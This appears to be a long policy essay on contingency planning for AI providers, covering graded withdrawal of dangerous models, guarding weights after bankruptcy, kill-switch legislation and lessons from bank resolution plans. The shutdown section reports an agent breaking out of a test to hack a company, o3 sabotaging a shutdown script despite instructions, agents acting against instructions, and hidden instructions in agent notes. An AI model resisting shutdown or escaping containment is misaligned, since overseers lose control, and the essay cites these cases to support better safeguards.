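Whether this is realistic depends on the amount of work and the number of people available. Suppose the hospital discharges 120 patients a day, and a doctor needs 5 minutes to check an AI draft or 20 minutes to write a summary from scratch. Losing the model adds 15 minutes per patient, or 30 hours of doctors' time a day. Overtime can cover that for two days. Over the 88-day gap after a withdrawal without notice, the extra work comes to 2,640 hours, and the hospital would need to hire about four more doctors or delay other care. If the bank screens two million payments a day and one person can review 200, it would need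 10,000 reviewers, which is impractical. Its fallback is an older program with fixed rules, which it would have to keep updated.

People may also have become worse at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had started to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. These were experienced doctors, and the change took only a few months. However, the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

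People who have only ever worked with the tool may have more trouble working without it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues report that high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with a version of ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than a control group, but scored 17% lower once they lost access. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. By analogy, a junior doctor who has never written a discharge summary unaided would be a weak backup, even though that doctor counts the same as any other in the staffing plan.

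Sudden loss of access is not always so harmful. Italy's privacy regulator caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians looked for ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), their later paper using more data, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few programmers had had time to forget how to work without it. An interruption today would affect people who have relied on much better tools for years.

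A hospital that names its doctors as the fallback should therefore have them practise writing summaries without the drafting tool. It could switch the tool off on one ward for a day each month, time the work and compare the errors. New doctors could write their first few dozen summaries by hand. This would take some staff time, but it would let the hospital measure how long an outage it can tolerate instead of guessing.

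## Shutting down a dangerous model and guarding its weights

A receiver with enough money can keep an ordinary model running until its users have moved to another service. If the model is dangerous, the developer has to shut it down even if the reserve could pay to keep it running. The weights will still exist after the shutdown, so anyone who obtains them and has suitable chips could start the model again.

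### Graded withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that developers prepare a range of responses to a dangerous model in advance. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. A shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from sale, cutting the power to its machines, destroying the model, or keeping it offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

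Two invented cases show how the choice of which customers to cut off or restrict depends on the threat. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users build agents that try to destabilise a small country and steal chip designs. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to defeat another company's filters and obtain a process for developing airborne rabies. This company concludes that attackers could break into approved customers' accounts, so it cuts everyone off and moves critical customers to weaker models or human operators.

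The approach works only while the developer controls access, so it can't help once a model's weights are public. The developer also has to be willing to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate once other businesses have built a model into their products. They recommend contracts that tell those businesses in advance which restrictions the developer may impose.

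### An orderly shutdown, step by step

Suppose a developer discovers that a widely used model can plan a serious attack on a power grid, but finds no sign that anyone has used it to do so. The developer has a few days to withdraw it.

The developer starts by closing sign-ups and suspending accounts it cannot verify. If ten million accounts use the model and 5,000 belong to verified critical users, this could remove 99.95% of accounts on the first day. But attackers will learn from the announcement that they have little time left, and some may already have access to the remaining accounts. Suspending a software vendor's account could also cut off hospitals that the developer doesn't know about.

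The developer then restricts what the model can do for the users who remain. The developer could block requests about industrial control systems, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, and turn off web browsing and code execution. The filter has to block enough requests to remove the danger, but blocking too many may stop an electricity company from repairing its own equipment. Removing a tool can also break an application without producing an error message.

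Next, critical users move to an older or weaker model. The developer needs to have that model loaded on enough chips, and users need to have tested it. The older model may share the fault, especially if the developer trained both from the same base. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions at once, which would leave users to rely on another company or on people.

Agents are harder to stop than chats because they act in other organisations' systems. For example, an agent might be stopped after taking money from one account but before paying it into another. The developer should normally let short, low-risk tasks finish, cancel the rest, and send each customer a log of what its agents did. If it suspects that the agents are acting against instructions, it should stop them all immediately and leave customers to repair half-finished work by hand. Giving the unfinished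 tasks to an older model is risky because the older model would read the dangerous model's notes and might follow instructions hidden in them.

Stopping an agent does not cancel its passwords and access keys. Some keys expire within an hour, but others last for months. An agent allowed to create accounts may also have created some accounts that nobody has listed. Usually only the customer can revoke this access, so the developer has to tell each customer which systems the agents could enter. An agent may also have rented a server or scheduled a program that will keep running without the model.

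The developer can now stop serving the model, including on the clouds that offer it to their own customers. If a cloud company controls those machines, the developer needs a contractual right to have them stopped. The developer must also stop its own staff from using the model. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Ending public access would not have stopped the unreleased model, since the public did not have access to it.

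A model might interfere with its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial and the model is now old, but the results are a good reason to run the stop command from a system that the model cannot reach.

Finally, the developer has to account for every copy of the weights. There are copies on serving machines, in backups, in escrow and in researchers' folders, as well as compressed and fine-tuned versions. Suppose there are 2,000 copies and the developer has a 99.9% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing at least one is:

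1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If every stored copy of the weights is encrypted, the developer can make them all useless by destroying all the keys, so it has to track a few keys instead of thousands of files. It still has to find any copy that somebody saved without encryption. Biologists have had the same trouble with smallpox. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found vials of the virus from the 1950s, decades after governments had agreed to keep it at only two laboratories.

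If attackers are already using the model, the developer has to stop serving it first and help users afterwards, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 in June. Critical users can then rely only on a backup they have already tested.

### What developers have promised

Most leading developers have written down conditions under which they would halt deployment or development of a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' policies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, while Cohere's has neither. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

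These clauses mainly concern models that a company has not yet released. METR identifies nine common elements, and none is a plan for the users of a withdrawn model, so a company could follow its halt clause and still leave a hospital without a service.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company has since dropped this pledge. One executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the new version, released in February, as a way to make its decisions more transparent and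 accountable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

METR's count predates that change. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that halts alone may achieve little, but competition is strongest among the most capable models, so a promise that depends on competitors' restraint is likely to fail when it matters most. An authority should not rely on such a promise when it plans for a shutdown.

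### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California came close to legally requiring some AI developers to be able to shut down their models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative, but only where the developer controlled them, so a leaked copy on someone else's computer would not have put the developer in breach. The developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol, with some redactions, that described in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown.

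The bill dealt with the effect on users in one sentence, which required the developer to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill defined that term to include systems vital to public health, so many hospitals would probably have qualified. It did not require the developer to keep a backup, warn users or help them move. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down a major customer's training and serving, but the bill did not require them to consider disruption.

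Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. That criticism was fair for continuity planning, since the harm from a shutdown depends on who uses the model. It is less convincing for the shutdown itself, because a model can be dangerous even if no one uses it in a high-risk setting.

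California's replacement for SB 1047, *SB 53*, became law in 2025. It kept the requirements to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, along with the sentence about critical infrastructure. Developers must explain how they would respond to a critical safety incident, but including a shutdown plan is optional. They usually have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

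European law goes further on withdrawal. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The accompanying code of practice commits its signatories, including most leading Western developers, to withdraw a model where necessary if its systemic risks become unacceptable. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to have a replacement ready for their users.

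### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, comes closest to graded withdrawal and contains the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The department would require companies to be able to stop a model and suspend individual accounts. When writing the rules, it would have to take into account the risk to critical infrastructure and consider slower measures, such as limiting a model's speed or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

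After an incident, the department could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The emergency provision does not repeat the duty to consider critical infrastructure, although a hospital would most need that protection in an emergency.

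The bill also has gaps that matter for a dangerous model. The department could issue an emergency order only if an incident had already occurred, such as a loss of control or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people. A test that revealed the power-grid ability would not be enough. The bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this definition could exclude an unreleased model, or a new owner who had just bought the weights from a bankrupt developer. The department could close such gaps when it updates the definitions.

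Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The bill specifies who would give the order, but it defines a loss of control so broadly that it includes any model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That could describe a trivial malfunction as well as a catastrophe.

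Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor and the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Guarding the weights of a bankrupt company

Bankruptcy makes shutdown harder, because a withdrawn model earns nothing but its weights still need protecting. Creditors would rather keep the money than spend it on security, and the security staff can find other jobs. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

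US courts have dealt with a similar problem involving toxic waste. Quanta Resources, a bankrupt oil processor, left contaminated oil at a site in New York. Its trustee abandoned the site because cleanup would cost more than the site was worth, and this ended the security measures that kept out intruders and prevented fires. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from an identified hazard.

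The precedent would help only if such a law existed for model weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard. A legislature could set one for any model that a developer or authority has withdrawn as unsafe, and the trustee would have to comply.

The wind-down reserve should pay for storing the weights after the service has closed. If secure storage cost $3 million a year, ten years would add $30 million to the $850 million in the earlier example. The money should go directly to the custodian, so that creditors can't cut security to save money.

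### Selling the weights

Creditors will usually want to sell the model, and the ability that makes it dangerous may also make it valuable. A hostile buyer might want it for cyberattacks, while a careless one might store it insecurely or remove the filters because they annoy customers.

SB 1047 would have defined a developer as whoever trained or substantially fine-tuned a model, and SB 53 also places its duties on the company that trains the model. Someone who buys finished weights and runs them unchanged could therefore escape the duties that bound the seller. An order withdrawing a model should apply to the weights themselves, so that it also binds any buyer.

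Export controls limit sales abroad, but the rules for weights are unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 suspension showed that the department can still restrict a named model within hours.

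Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. A trustee who let a bidder's engineers copy controlled weights for inspection could therefore break the law before agreeing to any sale. Bidders should test the model through an interface instead.

A foreign buyer may also need approval, even in a bankruptcy sale, from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases for threats to national security. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it with the committee's approval, but A123's government and military business went to an American buyer. A court could similarly sell a failed AI developer's data centres and ordinary software while keeping a dangerous model out of the sale.

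The committee's review can take 105 days or more, longer than the example hospital needs to switch. The review covers purchases of US businesses, and a file of weights sold without staff, customers or machines might not count as a business. Britain's National Security and Investment Act avoids this gap by letting ministers review purchases of assets, including information and software.

None of these rules requires a check that an American buyer can protect the weights. New Consensus objects to sales to large rivals, but for a dangerous model, a large rival with a good security team may be a safer buyer than a small investment firm. The buyer's security matters more than its nationality or market share, and the judge should ask an independent expert to examine that security before approving a sale.

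### Keeping or deleting the weights

There are good reasons to wait before deleting a dangerous model. Investigators may need the weights to find out why the model caused harm and whether it acted on someone's instructions. Destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation or a bankruptcy case could be a crime. Researchers could use them to check whether other models have the same fault, or to train filters against it.

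The withdrawal may also turn out to be a mistake. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had deleted it.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, which is another argument for storing a model rather than deleting it. Storage leaves the question open at little cost, since two terabytes of ordinary cloud storage cost about $50 a month, excluding security. However, a model with interests would not necessarily benefit from being stored, and a thief could run it in ways it would have refused.

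In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. It cited the possible welfare of models, the value of old models to users and researchers, and tests in which models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. The promise does not specify who would keep the weights if Anthropic ceased to exist. A bankruptcy trustee would probably treat them as property to sell. The preservation orders that New Consensus proposes would prevent deletion but would not guarantee safe storage.

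The main reason to delete a dangerous model's weights is that they could be stolen, and the risk grows the longer they are kept. If the chance of theft were 1% each year, it would be almost 10% over ten years. A later government or owner might also decide to use a model that an earlier one had locked away. Regulators have ordered deletion before, for a different reason. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

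| What happens to the weights | Can investigators study them? | Can the model return? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stores them | Yes | Yes | The company fails or changes its mind |
| Several custodians share the key | Yes, if enough agree | Yes, with some delay | Custodians collude or lose their shares |
| A government laboratory stores them | Yes | Yes | The government uses the model itself |
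| The company deletes them | No, only the records | No | The decision was wrong, or a copy survives |

Splitting the key to the encrypted weights among several custodians is probably the best start. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal nothing about it. The developer, a court, a government laboratory and two universities could each hold one share. No single custodian could misuse the weights, and if the developer went bankrupt, the other four could still decrypt them.

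Once investigators have finished, the custodians should decide again whether to keep the model. If it is still much more dangerous than anything publicly available, they should delete it, because a thief would gain a great deal. If other models have caught up, theft would add little danger, so researchers could keep it.

### Planning for the day after

AI companies are already preparing for a catastrophe, but apparently to manage the public reaction rather than to shut down a dangerous model. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a major AI disaster. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi in October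 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

OpenAI said its teams work through a range of possible scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that the planning includes tests of worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who might legislate quickly after a disaster. Curi does not describe any plan for moving hospitals or banks to another service. The companies may have such plans and keep them private, but then customers cannot use them to prepare.

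A disaster of this kind could leave critical users without their backups. If officials did not know which model was responsible, they might order several developers to stop at once. A hospital with a tested second provider could then lose both providers on the same afternoon and have to rely on its doctors alone.

A general shutdown could also hurt the people fighting the attack. According to Curi, most cybersecurity specialists think defenders will need AI to stop attacks that use freely available models. An emergency order should therefore name the models it covers and let verified defenders keep using the others.

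### Closing a solvent lab by choice

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want a leading lab to close while it is still solvent. They argue that governments would take the danger more seriously if a hugely valuable company shut down because of it. Labs often justify continuing by saying that their rivals would not stop, and a company that stopped first would at least test that claim.

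Critics reply that customers would move to a less careful competitor, which might also hire the staff. Rivals would soon be using the closing lab's chips. The public might conclude that the company had been losing to competitors and wanted an excuse to close. There is no close precedent, so both sides are guessing about how governments would react. When the US pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014, it gave up about $2 billion a year in sales but kept the rest of its business.

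OpenAI's charter makes a limited promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The staff revolt of November 2023 suggests how hard it would be to close the company against its employees' wishes. During the crisis Helen Toner, then a director, reportedly told executives that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

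Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. This gives directors some room to put safety first, but dissolving either company would normally require a vote by the holders of a majority of its shares.

Money is an even bigger obstacle. Anthropic's computing commitments would remain due, and without revenue it would probably go bankrupt. Its creditors could then press for the sale of the weights its directors had wanted nobody to use. Deleting the weights before then would destroy an asset worth billions and invite lawsuits, so the directors would need to arrange secure custody well before they announced a closure.

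A lab could instead stop training more powerful models but keep serving the ones it considers safe. With a margin like Anthropic's, the income could pay for a long withdrawal and perhaps for years of safety research. Competitors would eventually take its customers, but hospitals and banks would have time to leave. The lab would still have to renegotiate its contracts for future chips, and it would do better to put an exit clause in the next one before signing it.

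## Whether plans are used when failure comes

An AI provider would have to prepare its reserve, its standby operator and its shutdown steps long before anyone needed them. Bank living wills offer some evidence on whether such preparations get used. Regulators have graded the plans several times, and several banks failed in March 2023.

### How regulators graded the banks

Regulators first graded the plans in August 2014, when the FDIC's board called those of 11 large banks "not credible", although this was the banks' second attempt. The Federal Reserve also found the plans' assumptions unrealistic but did not join the formal finding, so the penalties in the Dodd-Frank Act did not apply. *What a way to make a living (will)*, a GlobalCapital editorial from the following week, agreed that the banks had failed but called the task nearly impossible, because managers must say what they would do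 if everything they planned went wrong.

In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Gould complains that they based this on expectations they had never published. Four of the five banks fixed their plans in time. Wells Fargo did not, and for a few months the agencies barred it from setting up new foreign banking entities or buying nonbank companies.

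The next serious problem was with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A failing bank may have to close or transfer huge numbers of them without causing losses elsewhere. In June 2024 the agencies found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup planned to do this. The FDIC wanted to give Citigroup the more serious grade, "deficiency", but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so the milder grade stood.

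By May 2026 all four had fixed the problem, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The agencies found no shortcomings in the latest plans from the eight largest US banks or the foreign banks. Gould, who also sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the letters. He doubted that there is "much incremental value in this exercise", according to the ABA Banking Journal.

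The banks got better at meeting the regulators' standards. But none of the eight has failed since 2012, so nobody knows whether a plan that passes would work better in a real failure than one that does not.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology startups and held their deposits. It grew very fast, passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, and filed its first plan in December 2022 under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks. The plan offered the FDIC a choice between selling the whole bank and selling it in parts.

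The FDIC was still reviewing the plan when the bank failed three months later. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, reconstructed the events in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. The FDIC had no time to look for a buyer before it took over on Friday 10 March. It first moved only the insured deposits to a temporary bank. On Sunday the government guaranteed all deposits, and the FDIC created a bridge bank to run the business. First Citizens bought the deposits and loans two weeks later.

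Signature Bank failed the same weekend, three months before its first plan was due. First Republic, which failed on 1 May, had filed a plan in December, but its previous plan dated from 2018. The FDIC had suspended this kind of planning for large banks between 2018 and 2021.

SVB's plan was of limited use. The FSB calls the information in such plans a helpful starting point, and the eventual sale resembled one of the options in SVB's plan. But the plan did not prepare anyone for the run or for the decision to protect every depositor. Gould guesses that neither the FDIC nor the bank had planned for the sequence of events that weekend.

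### Credit Suisse

The Swiss authorities had far more time. Their financial regulator, FINMA, began crisis meetings about Credit Suisse in the summer of 2022, valued the bank twice, and sent nearly final legal documents to foreign regulators on Saturday 18 March 2023. Under the plan in those documents, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders and converted more than 50 billion Swiss francs of bonds into new shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require.

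On Sunday the authorities arranged for UBS, the other big Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse. An emergency decree prevented both banks' shareholders from voting on the deal. The central bank provided large emergency loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. UBS gave up that guarantee in August. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, whereas under the plan they would have received nothing.

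The Swiss authorities feared that imposing losses on bondholders a week after the American bank failures would spread the panic, and they doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own. The finance minister said that winding up the bank according to plan was legally possible but would do "considerable" economic damage.

The FSB concludes that the system is sound because it gave the Swiss authorities an alternative they could have carried out. The FSB wrote the international standard it was assessing, so it had reason to judge it generously. Still, a workable fallback has some value even if nobody uses it. FINMA was ready to use it if the talks failed, which probably made the authorities less dependent on UBS.

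The plan's main weakness was that it prepared for only one outcome. The authorities had not planned to sell the whole bank during a resolution, because they thought it too large and complex. The Bank of England was more flexible with SVB's British subsidiary. It began the weekend expecting to put the subsidiary into insolvency but also prepared a sale, and sold it to HSBC for £1 within 72 hours. An AI provider's plan should likewise prepare for a sale, a temporary operator and a closure, since a receiver cannot know in advance whether a buyer will appear.

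### Zhang's argument about panics

In *Too Scared to Use*, an Iowa Law Review article, Zhang (2026) explains why officials in both countries turned to guarantees and rescues. Living wills and the FDIC's reserve power deal with one firm at a time. Resolving a single failing firm may protect the others, but it does little when the trouble is widespread. Even if SVB had been resolved in an orderly way, depositors at other banks would not have known whether their money was safe. The government tried to reassure them with the deposit guarantee and a lending programme open to all banks.

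Zhang also argues that officials will rarely try an untested tool during a panic, because a mistake could cause a recession, powerful people are demanding a rescue, and officials cannot yet tell whether the trouble is confined to one firm. Each time they avoid the tool, it remains untested and becomes less credible. Zhang would therefore extend the regime to somewhat smaller institutions, so that officials could practise when less was at stake.

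The American evidence is more mixed than Zhang suggests. The FDIC did put all three banks into receivership, and their shareholders lost their money. The authorities improvised the guarantee for uninsured depositors, but they also used receivership and bridge banks, as they had before, which supports Zhang's point about practice.

The hesitation would be worse for AI, because no official has ever taken over an AI provider. Ministers would be tempted to lend money to a failing company that serves hundreds of hospitals rather than try a new procedure. An authority should first use its powers on a company closer in size to Character.AI, even one that few people depend on.

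### The document and the changes it forces

The FDIC collected 914 living wills from 163 institutions between 2012 and 2023. These plans are expensive to prepare. Zhang cites a US government audit of the early years, which found that banks spent between 55,000 and about a million hours a year on each plan. A million hours is roughly a year's work for 500 full-time employees. The most expensive plan cost $105 million a year.

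Gould, who used to draft these plans, describes them as a compliance exercise and says they are too long for anyone to consult in a crisis. He proposes that holding companies file every five to ten years and that insured banks stop filing separate plans. The FDIC could then spend more on developing its own skills, such as running auctions. He also cites an estimate that resolving failed banks has cost at least $45 billion more than necessary over fifteen years. He worries that planning contributed to this, but offers no direct evidence that it did.

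Others want to keep the plans but make them more practical. Five days after Gould's speech, the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) described a shift among regulators from writing plans to testing them. The European Union's resolution authority has published guidance on how banks should run tests, and Brazil now requires simulations. Switzerland intends to prepare for more than one kind of resolution and to make banks arrange collateral in advance for central bank loans.

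In the Risk.net opinion piece *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea*, Bautzer (2026) opposes cuts to the plans because banking crises are avoidable even though bank failures are inevitable. *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*, another Risk.net article, reports that some people in the industry think the details the FDIC proposes to cut have little practical value, while others expect the cuts to leave regulators with less information and older data.

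Better Markets, a campaign group, goes much further in *The Banking Agencies Must Strengthen Resolution Planning* (2023), claiming that up-to-date, workable plans would have prevented the 2023 failures. That is hard to believe of SVB, which had lost heavily on its bonds as interest rates rose. A plan for selling the bank would not have recovered those losses.

The argument for using plans to force repairs predates the first banks' filings. The Minneapolis Fed's *Forcing Financial Institution Change Through Credible Recovery/Resolution Plans* had already pointed out that dangerous decisions build up over years, while the final decline can be very quick. GlobalCapital dismisses living wills as a concept but approves of simpler legal structures, contracts that survive a failure, and reliable information on demand. *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, a note to banks from the consultancy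 Patomak Global Partners, says planning has improved banks' data and their ability to keep operating during disruptions.

The events of 2023 support this view. Credit Suisse could produce mid-month accounts within five days, which helped FINMA cut its preparation time for a resolution from as much as ten days to five. FDIC staff had rehearsed bridge banks and set up two quickly. SVB, by contrast, had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve and had not arranged the necessary collateral, so a written plan for emergency borrowing would not have helped.

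Zhang doubts that planning improves how banks are run, because firms that repeatedly go through the process learn to bear the burden without changing much. That is a reason to measure directly what firms change. An AI provider's plan could be fairly short, mainly a list of dependencies, contracts and people, provided that someone regularly tests whether it works.

### Four tests for an AI plan

The UK already requires its critical third parties to test whether they can keep disruption within their limits. For an AI provider, tests should also cover what happens when the provider itself is gone. The pass marks below are for the example hospital, which needs 90 days to switch providers and can manage for two days without its note-writing software.

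| Test | What the reviewer measures | Pass mark for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Timed switch-over | Days until a second provider's drafts are accurate enough | Funded notice plus two days |
| Restart from deposited materials | Hours until a standby operator can serve the model | 48 hours |
| Unannounced withdrawal | Hours until a backup or staff can do the work | 48 hours |
| Draw on the reserve | Days until money reaches a cloud host | Before the first bill is due |

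In a timed switch-over, the hospital sends a sample of real notes to the second provider, and doctors compare its drafts with those they normally receive. The test runs from the day of notice until the new drafts meet an error rate agreed in advance. Suppose the hospital had estimated 90 days but the test takes 120. A plan that funds 88 days of service would leave the hospital without it for 32 days, when it can tolerate only two. The provider would have to fund 118 days, or the hospital would have to switch faster.

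The standby operator should do its trial restart without help from the developer's engineers. Otherwise it won't discover that the instructions leave out a password or a step that everyone at the developer knew by heart. If the test used 1,000 chips for three days at $3 an hour each, the computing would cost $216,000, very little compared with what banks spend on their plans. A restart that takes a day would be fast enough for the hospital but not for the bank, which can go without fraud screening for only four hours and so needs a second provider that is already connected.

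A withdrawal drill should come without warning, because people prepare for a scheduled test. The authority could ask the provider to block one customer's account at a random time. The first drills should last perhaps four hours for the hospital and 20 minutes for the bank, much less than the outage each can tolerate. Someone at the customer must be able to stop the drill at once if it endangers a patient. A short drill shows whether the backup starts, but not whether doctors could manage for two days, so the hospital still needs its own practice at working without the tool.

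Testing a few customers can give false comfort. Suppose 15 of 300 hospitals have a backup that would fail. If the authority tests ten hospitals at random, it has a 59% chance of missing all 15. It would have to test 54 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reasonable compromise would be to test every hospital's connection to its backup automatically and run full drills at a smaller number.

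The authority should also remove two providers at once in some tests. Zhang's criticism of bank plans applies to an AI plan that works only while every other provider is healthy.

### Exercises that already exist

Regulators have run parts of these tests in other settings. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a successful cyberattack and required 28 of them to actually recover their systems. The same year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two discussion exercises on AI security incidents with government agencies and companies, the second of which focused on the financial sector. Such exercises help people learn whom to call, but they do not measure how long a repair takes.

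Technology companies run more realistic drills. Netflix uses software that shuts down its machines at random during working hours, and it practises losing an entire region of Amazon's cloud. When part of that cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix recovered quickly and credited the practice. Google's annual disaster exercises can include pretending that key employees are unreachable, which is close to the situation a receiver would face.

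GitHub has used brief shutoffs to find customers who had missed a notice. Before it stopped accepting passwords for certain operations in 2021, it rejected them for a few hours on announced days, so that software still using passwords failed while there was time to fix it. AI developers could do the same before retiring a model. Kim found that some programmers learned of a retirement only from an error message, which suggests that brief shutoffs would help.

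In August 2025, OpenAI in effect tested a sudden withdrawal, unintentionally, when it released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, some because they had grown attached to the model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about a day. Business software that called GPT-4o directly was unaffected. The episode showed that a developer can misjudge how much people depend on a model, even when it can see how often they use it.

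All of these exercises assume that the owner still exists and wants to restore the service. An AI plan also needs an exercise in which an outside operator restarts it.

### How often to renew the plan

If an AI provider filed every two years, like the largest US banks, and replaced its main model every four months, its plan would on average be three models out of date when it failed. The general formula, for a failure that could come at any time, is:

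models out of date = time between filings / (2 × time between models)

With Gould's ten-year interval, the plan would be 15 models behind.

Rewriting the whole plan for each new model would recreate the paperwork that Gould criticises. Contracts, ownership and the size of the reserve change more slowly than models do, so the provider could review them once a year. It should update the deposited materials and repeat the restart test before a new model takes over any critical function. A hospital that stays on an older model still needs a valid restart test for that model.

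Some events should also trigger an immediate update, such as the loss of a cloud host, a change of owner or a sharp fall in cash. In banking, Capital One filed an interim update after it bought the card company Discover, ahead of its next full plan, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). SVB shows why a newly important firm should not get a year or more to write its first plan. An AI provider should have to supply a basic version within about three months of designation, even if the restart test comes later.

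### Who should review it

Reviewing the plans is a lot of work. The Federal Reserve had 144 people assessing bank plans in 2015. There are far fewer AI providers than banks, but few officials know how to judge a restart on thousands of chips.

The authority that designates critical functions should give the final grade, because the disagreements between the FDIC and the Federal Reserve in 2014 and 2024 made it unclear who was responsible. It could ask a government AI institute to check the shutdown procedures and an insolvency specialist to check the contracts. The standby operator would run the restart, but it may be a competitor, so it should report measurements and not grade the results. If private auditors take part, the authority should choose them, because an auditor that depends on the provider for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

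The authority can easily address Gould's complaint about unpublished expectations by publishing the pass marks well before the first tests and changing them only after consultation. It can still keep the dates of drills secret.

### What the public can see

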